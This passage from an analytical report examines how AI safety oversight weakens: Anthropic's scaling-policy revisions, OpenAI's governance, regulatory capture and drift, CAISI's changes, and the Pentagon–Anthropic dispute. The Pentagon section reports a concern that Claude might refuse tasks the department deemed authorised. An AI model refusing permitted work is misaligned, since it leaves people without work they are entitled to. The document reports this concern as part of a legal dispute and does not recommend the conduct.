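| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of three; signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own prompt more tests, not automatic safeguards | A threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | |
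| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause alone | Regular public Risk Reports, published safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Anthropic's outside trustees can request a review and must approve the reviewers |

### The argument against pausing alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Duffy and Eadicicco quote him in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. They note that the change came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over other Anthropic safeguards, but they found no clear link. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor.

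Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. He is married to Anthropic's president.

His argument starts from the fact that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stops, less careful ones carry on, and some would treat the pause as an opportunity. The careful company then loses its lead, and with it much of its ability to study the most advanced models and influence governments.

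Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful company is first to build a very powerful system, and 10% if a careless one is. A careful company that carries on has a 50% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 7.5%. If it pauses alone, its chance of being first drops to 10%, and the overall risk rises to 9.5%.

A lone pause can still be worthwhile if it changes what others do. Let *s* be the chance that it leads to rules that cut the risk to 1%. The overall risk after a pause is then

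(1 − *s*) × 9.5% + *s* × 1%

This is below 7.5% once *s* exceeds about 24%. Karnofsky gives no figure, but he clearly thinks the chance is low at present, because of what he calls the "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices build weapons. More than nine months later, after much research, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to show the public. Karnofsky expects it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a lone pause could be right one day, but has very little confidence that anyone can write down in advance the circumstances that would justify it.

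Karnofsky has another argument that would apply even if rivals did not matter much. Anthropic's next thresholds seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this protection in time without stopping development, possibly for years. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

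The judgements were getting harder. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument rather than a pause, but crossing a later one would have had much more serious consequences.

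Karnofsky's argument implies that a very harsh consequence at the last step of correction can lower the detection rate at the first. This is plausible, and it is stronger than the point about competition because it concerns something Anthropic could observe in its own work. But Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let someone who would lose nothing by saying yes decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The Gujarat reform took that approach with pollution audits. Version 3.0 makes honest findings less damaging to Anthropic, but it also weakens the consequences they trigger.

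### Was it ever binding?

Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* drew a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. One participant recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

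The critics object mainly to the word "commitment". One argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the rule at any time. Karnofsky answers that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. That internal resistance is some constraint, but a binding commitment needs someone the company cannot overrule. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up, so nobody independent of Anthropic's own structure could refuse a change.

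Other critics dispute the premises of the competition argument. One says that AI companies help create political will, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. If so, *s* in the example above depends on what Anthropic says, and dropping the commitment could have lowered it. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators might now dismiss the industry's safety recommendations as empty talk. But they might equally conclude that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation, which he believes is true.

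The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals. If the risk with the careful company in front is 9% instead of 5%, a pause is worthwhile once *s* exceeds about 4.5%. Every developer can believe it is the careful one, and each would earn more by acting on that belief. Anthropic's judgement may still be right, but Anthropic is poorly placed to be the only one making it.

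The damage to trust may extend beyond Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Karnofsky answers that no frontier company would have kept such a promise, and that it is better to admit this early than to abandon the promise in a crisis. If he is right, the old policy gave outsiders false reassurance, and critics lost less in February 2026 than they thought.

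### When a promise falls due

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its makers can foresee that they will have good reason to abandon it when the time comes. Suppose a promise to pause is worth $100 million to a company today, in trust, recruits and influence over future laws. There is a 10% chance that the company will ever have to pause, which would cost it $500 million. The expected cost is $50 million, so the promise is worth making. If the company later reaches the point where it promised to pause, it has already received the early benefits. Keeping the promise would now cost $500 million, and breaking it would cost perhaps $200 million in lost reputation, so the company breaks it.

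This example can happen even if the company made its promise in good faith and has learned nothing new about the danger. The cost of a pause also grows with the company, and Anthropic was far larger in 2026 than in 2023. Unless the penalty for breaking the promise grows as fast, the promise gets weaker every year even though its wording stays the same.

Time inconsistency predicts that companies will loosen a limit shortly before it would constrain them, when the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious but revising it is still less embarrassing than breaching it. Version 3.0 fits this prediction, since Anthropic's leaders thought the next thresholds might be less than two years away. Karnofsky gives the nearness of those thresholds as a reason for acting when they did, because a last-minute change would have sent a much worse signal to other companies.

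Version 2.2 is an even better example. Before it, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, those who were highly sophisticated and state-compromised. Version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first put ASL-3 into operation. Karnofsky says that people had read the standard differently, and that stopping technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The new wording did settle a real confusion, but Anthropic had learned that the stricter reading was hard to meet, not that such insiders were less of a threat.

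People learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it, so an honest change to a limit would often come just when it suits the company. Convenient timing therefore does not prove a bad motive. A better test is whether the company could have given its reason for the change when it made the promise.

By that test, the reasons for version 3.0 are mixed. Everyone involved knew about competition from the start. METR's original proposal in 2023 discussed what a developer should do if others rushed ahead, and Anthropic later wrote its footnote for the same case. Version 3.0 itself concedes that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press on "has not yet arisen". The grey zone was less expected, because METR's proposal had assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when models became dangerous, and Anthropic found after May 2025 that they didn't. The pressure on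 Anthropic's assessors also seems to have been unexpected. These two problems are reasons to redesign the thresholds, but they don't by themselves show that a company should stop promising to hold back.

Anthropic's explanations have also not been entirely consistent. Karnofsky writes that the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that the lack of political support for regulation was not new. But Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the revision reflected "heightened competition" and the absence of effective regulation. People in one organisation can support a decision for different reasons, but the differing explanations make it harder for outsiders to say what Anthropic learned.

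A law can make it more expensive for companies to break their promises, but it may also lead them to promise less. The fines in California's SB-53, for example, give developers a reason to publish undemanding frameworks. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so SB-53 may not have influenced version 3.0 of the policy much. Legislators would avoid the problem of undemanding frameworks if they set minimum requirements themselves. GovAI notes that SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all drew on frameworks like Anthropic's, so a company that loosens its framework may also lower the requirements in the next law.

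### Duties that cost little speed

Even if competition justifies dropping a unilateral pause, it is a poor reason to test or disclose less. Publishing test results does not give rivals months of progress, as a pause could. Testing takes staff time, and disclosure can reveal trade secrets or embarrass the company, but these drawbacks are small compared with those of stopping work.

Anthropic, for example, lengthened the interval between its tests. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of them had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but three extra months was more than a three-day delay called for, and Anthropic could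 have hired more testers or started earlier. The harm is limited because a large increase in the computing effectively used for training triggers a new test in any case. Anthropic did not mention rivals when it explained the change, and mentioning them would not have strengthened its case.

Version 3.0 took a different direction. It dropped the most expensive duty but expanded several cheap ones.

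| Duty | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| What most staff see | Summaries with sensitive details removed | The full Risk Report |
| Board and trustees | Learn of a decision to go ahead before the company acts on it | Learn of it promptly after executives approve the report; must approve it themselves if it relies heavily on the risk from rivals |
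| Outside review | Anthropic asks experts for advice | Compulsory if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information |
| Notice to the US government | When a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Not among the governance commitments |

This pattern supports Anthropic's account of its motives, because a company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to start publishing more about its risks. But two of the changes are harder to justify by competition. Anthropic no longer promises to tell the government about a dangerous model, even though doing so takes almost no time. New laws may have made a separate promise less important. Executives also no longer have to inform the board and the trustees before going ahead, except where board and trustee approval is required.

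The rule on outside review is also weaker than it could be. Anthropic must commission a review only once a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Karnofsky's reasons for this are unrelated to competition. He writes that a reviewer with access to secrets could criticise the company unfairly, and Anthropic would have little recourse. There were also few suitable candidates and almost no experience with such reviews. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower, and that a lack of time partly explains why it isn't. Since then Anthropic has done more than its policy required by strengthening the trustees' role in reviews and letting METR work inside the company. That is to its credit, but a written duty to commission reviews would matter most if the company no longer wanted them.

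Competition is an even weaker justification for xAI's retreat from its commitment to outside testing. Any case for that change would need a reason other than speed, such as evidence that the outside tests found nothing useful.

Karnofsky accepts that the text of version 3.0 can't force a company to write a good Risk Report. He hopes that outsiders will compare different companies' reports and shame the worst into improving. That could make the reports better. However, a reader who finds an alarming passage can't stop the model, so disclosure corrects a decision only if someone with the power to refuse is willing to do so.

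### Four days in November

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*.

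The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay or the investors keep funding the company, and without them there would have been little left to govern. It also had a limited view of the company, because a board learns much of what it knows from the chief executive, and this board had just declared that it didn't trust what Altman told it.

An override can become weaker when someone uses it and fails. The people most willing to refuse lose their positions, and their successors have seen what happened. Staff and investors learn that resistance works. Suppose that a director will refuse only if

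*h* · *G* > (1 − *h*) · *L*

where *h* is the chance that the refusal will hold, *G* is the good it would do if it held, and *L* is what the director loses if others reverse it, including any later chance to influence the company. At *h* = 80%, the director will refuse whenever *G* is more than a quarter of *L*. If a failed attempt lowers *h* to 40%, *G* has to be more than one and a half times *L*. The matter must then be six times as important before the director acts, although nobody has touched the power itself.

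By the same reasoning, a refusal that holds makes the next one easier. One episode can't show which effect is more common. This one is also weak evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive over a breakdown in trust, not over safety concerns. Employees who rallied behind a popular chief executive might not have protested a product delay. The board might also have kept more of them on its side if it had given them a specific, checkable reason, though that is speculation.

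### Who can refuse now?

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business and owns 26% of it. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker describes, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own thresholds.

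This power is much more usable than the one the board had in 2023, because delaying one model doesn't put the whole company at risk and gives staff less reason to revolt. The memorandum also puts the power in writing with a public authority, so OpenAI can't remove it as easily as it could edit a safety framework.

The committee's independence is less certain because it belongs to the foundation, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote. He knows the subject well, since Anthropic modelled its first policy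 on a framework that he and METR's predecessor were developing.

Aprill adds that outsiders can't tell how well the company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. They can't easily check whether the committee sees raw test results or only what management prepares for it. Refusing would also cost the foundation money. If halting an important model reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. Even committee members who own no shares could see that loss as a reason to approve the model.

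In ordinary cases Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, has the final say on whether a model is safe enough. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI can hold back a model when its managers agree. A harder test would be a model that the committee wanted to stop and Altman wanted to release.

Anthropic gives the power to people further from the business, but it is a blunter power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to its prospectus, as Stokel-Walker reports it, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. New shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, which protects the company from a takeover by investors who care only about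 profit, but also protects the founders from everyone except the trustees.

The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

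Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fills part of that gap. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, and they send each Risk Report to the board and the trustees afterwards. Both bodies must approve a report in advance if the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway. This gives each body a veto when the company relies on the argument most likely to excuse a risky decision. But executives write the report, so they can strongly influence how much the case seems to depend on that argument. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the trustees' approval.

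The trustees have since gained better information. From April 2026, under version 3.2, they receive regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewer. These powers are modest, but the trustees could use them often without starting a crisis.

To stop a release that executives and the board wanted, the trustees would probably have to replace directors. That would resemble what OpenAI's board did in 2023, and the listing could make it more costly. The share price would react within minutes, and employees' shares would lose value. The trustees would lose no money, so in the condition above their *L* is mostly the loss of future influence. Their *h* is unknown. Given the company's history, Anthropic's employees might support trustees who acted for safety reasons, but they would also have more money at stake than OpenAI's employees had, if their shares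 are worth more and easier to sell.

### Keeping the title

Most people who object to an AI company's decisions have no formal veto. They work in ethics, safety or responsible-AI teams that review products and advise the managers in charge. Such a team can lose its influence while keeping its name, staff and place on the organisation chart.

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for this gap. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that a structure that earns approval may interfere with daily work. An organisation can avoid this conflict by decoupling the two, keeping the structure visible to outsiders while the work goes on separately. It then has good reason not to look closely at what the structure achieves. For example, a company might count how many products its ethics team reviewed, but not how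 many the team changed.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the idea to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The paper uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. It distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language mainly to look responsible. An ethics team set up in good faith can still be suppressed later, when competition gets tougher.

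Several of the mechanisms he describes weaken a particular step of correction. Shorter development cycles leave less time for checks, so companies detect fewer problems. Employees raise fewer concerns when they expect no result or fear for their jobs. When a team can only advise, managers uphold fewer of its objections. Engineering, legal, policy and product teams may also share responsibility, so that a concern passes from one to another without anyone having to decide.

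For Google, Frimpong points to the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which he describes as dismissals, and to reports of restructuring and cuts in ethics teams. For OpenAI, he cites the resignations of prominent safety researchers and changes to safety-focused research. He argues that oversight at Meta tended to come after a product's release. He found much less visible conflict at Microsoft, which had a formal review process before the recent surge in AI products.

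This evidence is qualitative and fairly thin. Frimpong worked from public documents and press reports, coded them alone and interviewed nobody. He chose companies partly because they had documented controversies or internal disputes, so he was likely to find tension between ethics and speed. He treats Microsoft as consistent with the theory even though it showed little open conflict, which makes it unclear what would count as a counterexample. The cases show that ethics teams can have prominent titles but little authority. They don't establish that the teams lost authority over time, or that competition was the cause, because he didn't measure any team's influence at two points in time.

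Decoupling isn't inevitable either. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic's safeguards against misuse for weapons affected the work of departments that had other priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many decisions across the company that could weaken the safeguards, and Anthropic had published a report explaining why it believed they were adequate. When someone proposed a change, Karnofsky writes, colleagues often pointed out that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". He isn't sure the safeguards deserved all that effort, and he helped to invent the policy whose success he describes. But the mechanism is simple enough for other companies to copy. Ethics teams that only advise usually lack it, because managers can overrule them without a public explanation.

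## How does political pressure weaken public oversight?

Unlike most ethics teams, public regulators have the legal authority to demand records, refuse approval or impose fines, and a company cannot simply overrule them. But politicians appoint regulators' leaders, set their budgets and write their mandates, so they can weaken a regulator without repealing any of its rules. Regulated companies can also apply pressure to weaken regulators.

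### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator favours the interests of those it regulates over the public's. The best-known account of the idea is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries want regulation because the state can keep out competitors or fix prices, and that they offer politicians votes and campaign money in return.

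On this account, the industry usually wins because each company has more at stake than each member of the public. If a rule cost five companies $100 million each and brought $10 each to 100 million people, the public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would spend an afternoon studying the rule for $10.

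Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits tended to be looser where farmers had more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, so trucks threatened them less. This suggests that interest groups shaped the rules. But heavy trucks did damage roads, so the pattern doesn't show that other limits would have served the public better.

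Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. An industry may like a decision that is also right, so its approval alone does not prove capture. They say proof requires a defensible account of what the public interest called for and evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. It also requires evidence that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

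FedRAMP's approval of GCC High meets only part of this standard. Microsoft pressed for the approval, and the reviewers' doubts went unanswered. But agencies already depended on the product, so it is debatable what the public interest required by then. Their dependence might also have led to the same decision without any lobbying.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only under strong capture. The industries Stigler described mostly wanted regulation, because it kept rivals out. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for capture by industries that want less regulation, and AI companies are more often accused of this kind.

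### Fewer people, the same duties

A government can weaken oversight by dismissing overseers instead of persuading them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently reviews new American weapons. Its staff fell by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). If the number of weapons programmes stays the same, each remaining employee must cover almost four times as many. Hegseth said the cuts were meant to save money, although the department later proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027.

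The office has also removed its annual reports from public view, although the law requires it to publish them online. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for new reports, but it is a poor reason to hide old ones, because they had been public for years and any serious adversary has presumably copied them.

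Staff numbers measure the resources available for oversight, not how well it works. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, a drop of 28%. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, the lawmakers who asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the cuts acknowledge that little is known about their effects. The agency may have dropped its least useful work first, or lost the people who were hardest to replace.

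The government's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions at the agency, but in June 2026 the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people. He expected rebuilding to take about a year, possibly longer, and to start only once the Senate confirms a new director. Cuts made over months can therefore leave an agency short of staff for years, even if the same administration reverses them.

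### A rule that stands still

Policy drift is a change in what a rule achieves when the rule stays the same but the conditions it applies to change. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described it in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). American social programmes had survived most attempts to cut them, but they covered less of the risk people faced as jobs, families and employers' benefits changed. Opponents who could not repeal a programme could still weaken it by blocking updates. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009, and by 2025 it had lost about a third of its purchasing power.

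AI changes faster than prices do, so a fixed threshold in an AI rule can become outdated quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level. After two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the computing, well below the threshold. As training budgets grow, the threshold will also catch more models that are no longer remarkable. Drift can therefore make the same rule too lax for some models and too strict for others. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models below it, but it has to decide to do so.

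In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue that whether drift is more likely than other kinds of change depends on whether opponents can veto a new rule and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing the old one.

| | Officials have little freedom | Officials have much freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can veto change | Layering: new rules on top of old ones | Drift: the old rule stays and its effect changes |
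| Opponents cannot veto change | Displacement: new rules replace old ones | Conversion: the old rule serves a new purpose |

The theory predicts tendencies, and real cases often mix the four. But it suggests that protecting a rule against repeal is not enough, because people who cannot repeal it may let it drift instead.

### What a successor inherits

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of conversion in governments that use AI in administration. Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary bureaucracy, the leader has to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some will refuse or leak. If the agency has built its reviews around a language model, loyal officials can revise a decision until it passes, then reuse what worked in other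 cases.

The model has three stages. In the first, legislators and agencies set safeguards, which are slow to build. These can limit how many versions of a proposal officials may submit for review, keep reviewers separate from the people who carry out decisions, and help courts reverse bad decisions quickly. In the second stage, the government adopts AI-assisted review under pressure to save money or reduce delays, and chooses its scale and codification. The scale *x* is the share of official decisions that go through the review, and the codification *s* measures, from 0 to 1, how standardised and repeatable the review is. In the third stage, a new and possibly authoritarian government takes over.

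As a government sends more decisions through the review, it tends to settle more of them by fixed criteria, because staff can double-check only so many uncertain cases.

The law clearly permits some actions and clearly forbids others, but leaves a large contested area between them. The review must still either pass each action or flag it for delay, revision or blocking. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the alignment surface, a term unrelated to AI alignment in the broader sense. Insiders who can submit one version after another learn where the boundary lies. The more consistent the review is, the more they learn from each result about the next case.

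An authoritarian successor can break clear rules openly and hope that nobody stops it, or it can look for harmful actions that pass. In the basic version of the model, the probability that this second, covert kind of abuse succeeds is

*P* = 1 − exp(−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*))

Here *μ*₀ represents the openings that exist even without standardised review, and *η* represents how easily insiders can exploit the review. Stronger safeguards lower both. If *T* is the highest probability of covert abuse that a country will tolerate, the system becomes dangerous once

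*μ*₀ + *ηxs* > −ln(1 − *T*)

A successor can probably exploit the boundary once the number of decisions they can try and the consistency of the answers together outweigh the safeguards. If *μ*₀ is 0.05, *η* is 1 and *T* is 20%, the right side is about 0.22. At a codification of 0.5, the country then crosses the threshold when the review covers about 35% of decisions. If stronger safeguards halve *η*, the country doesn't cross it until the review covers about 69%.

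Codification starts out as protection, because records and fixed criteria make open abuse easier to detect and reverse. Let *F*₀ be the probability that open abuse succeeds. Peterson assumes that codification reduces *F*₀ quickly at first and then more slowly, once it has dealt with the blatant violations. Further codification increases the total risk when

(1 − *F*₀) · *ηx* > −d*F*₀/d*s*

The right side is the open abuse that slightly more codification still prevents. The left side is the covert abuse that the added codification makes possible, counted only where open abuse would have failed. An example with invented numbers shows the reversal. The review covers 60% of decisions, *μ*₀ stays at 0.05, *η* stays at 1, and open abuse succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − *s*)².

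| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| Half (*s* = 0.5) | 12.5% | 30% | 38% |
| Full (*s* = 1) | 0% | 48% | 48% |

Total risk is lowest just below half codification. Moving from half to full codification eliminates open abuse but increases covert abuse by a larger amount. Safeguards that halve *η* would reduce the risk at full codification from 48% to 30%.

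A temporary crisis can push a country over the threshold permanently. Pressure to process cases faster increases scale and codification, while safeguards that need new laws and independent staff lag behind. A democratic government that takes over after the pressure eases inherits a system that many services depend on, and may find it worthwhile to undo only part of the expansion.

One version of Peterson's model separates the two effects of codification. In that version, records that help overseers never increase the risk, and uniform criteria that insiders can learn never reduce it. A government could therefore keep full logs but restrict who gets repeated feedback from the review. Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records.

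All of this is theory, with proposed tests but no data yet. The reversal depends on the assumption that, once codification is advanced, insiders gain from consistent criteria faster than overseers do. Peterson acknowledges that the reversal can disappear if clearer criteria shrink the contested area fast enough. Outsiders can also learn from a stable boundary. In Gujarat, so many pollution readings fell just below the legal limit that the pattern exposed the auditors' misreporting, and a court could look for similar clustering among government decisions that barely passed.

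He makes three predictions. The first is that, after a change of government, contested actions that still pass official procedure will be more common where AI-assisted review covers more decisions and applies more stable criteria. The second is that this effect will be strongest where insiders get fast feedback and review is closely tied to carrying decisions out. The third is that governments will undo only part of any expansion that a crisis brought about. The third prediction is a weak test, because ordinary bureaucratic inertia would produce the same result. The first two are more distinctive, but testing them requires comparable agencies that had automated to different degrees before power changed hands.

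### One centre, three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models by agreement with their developers. The institute had no power to demand a test or stop a release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

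The change redirected the institute but removed no legal power, because it had none. The Commerce Department kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre's new tasks also cover rival countries' AI systems and include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That description fits the testing, but a body that both tests an industry's products and defends the industry abroad has conflicting duties. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear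 power.

In late September 2026, an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order applies the new term to the same technologies for now, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. The centre is now called CAISSI, and apart from the terminology, the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the one from 2025. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent.)

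In 2026 the centre changed in ways that its task lists did not show. It got a new director in April, who lost the job within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director took over as acting head. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials then said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre has not stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists new guidance from it on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

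CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that three senior officials of the centre will move to the White House. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while supporters hoped for more influence and money. Both effects are possible. The centre cannot stop the release of a dangerous model, so a White House that listened to it could do more than a published report could. But if the White House ignored a finding, the public might never know, now that the reports have stopped.

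There is little evidence of capture by industry. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are depriving their overseer of resources. The request would be consistent with developers preferring a friendly federal tester to binding laws, but Carpenter and Moss would require evidence of that intent before calling it capture.

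The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If that stays flat while models become more numerous and harder to test, the centre's oversight will weaken even without another change to its mandate.

In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for one secretary to convert the centre into something else. Congress could still underfund the centre, because authorising money permits later spending but does not require it.

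### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company acted as a check on the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

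The government's stated reason was reliability. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon feared the company might change the model so that it refused tasks the department considered authorised and necessary.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, held one designation unlawful. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions but held that the law in its own case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic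 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as not treating a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply-chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

After the September ruling, one designation was unlawful and the other was valid. But the Washington judges delayed the effect of their decision, and Anthropic was considering further review. Neither outcome bars the company from the federal government as a whole.

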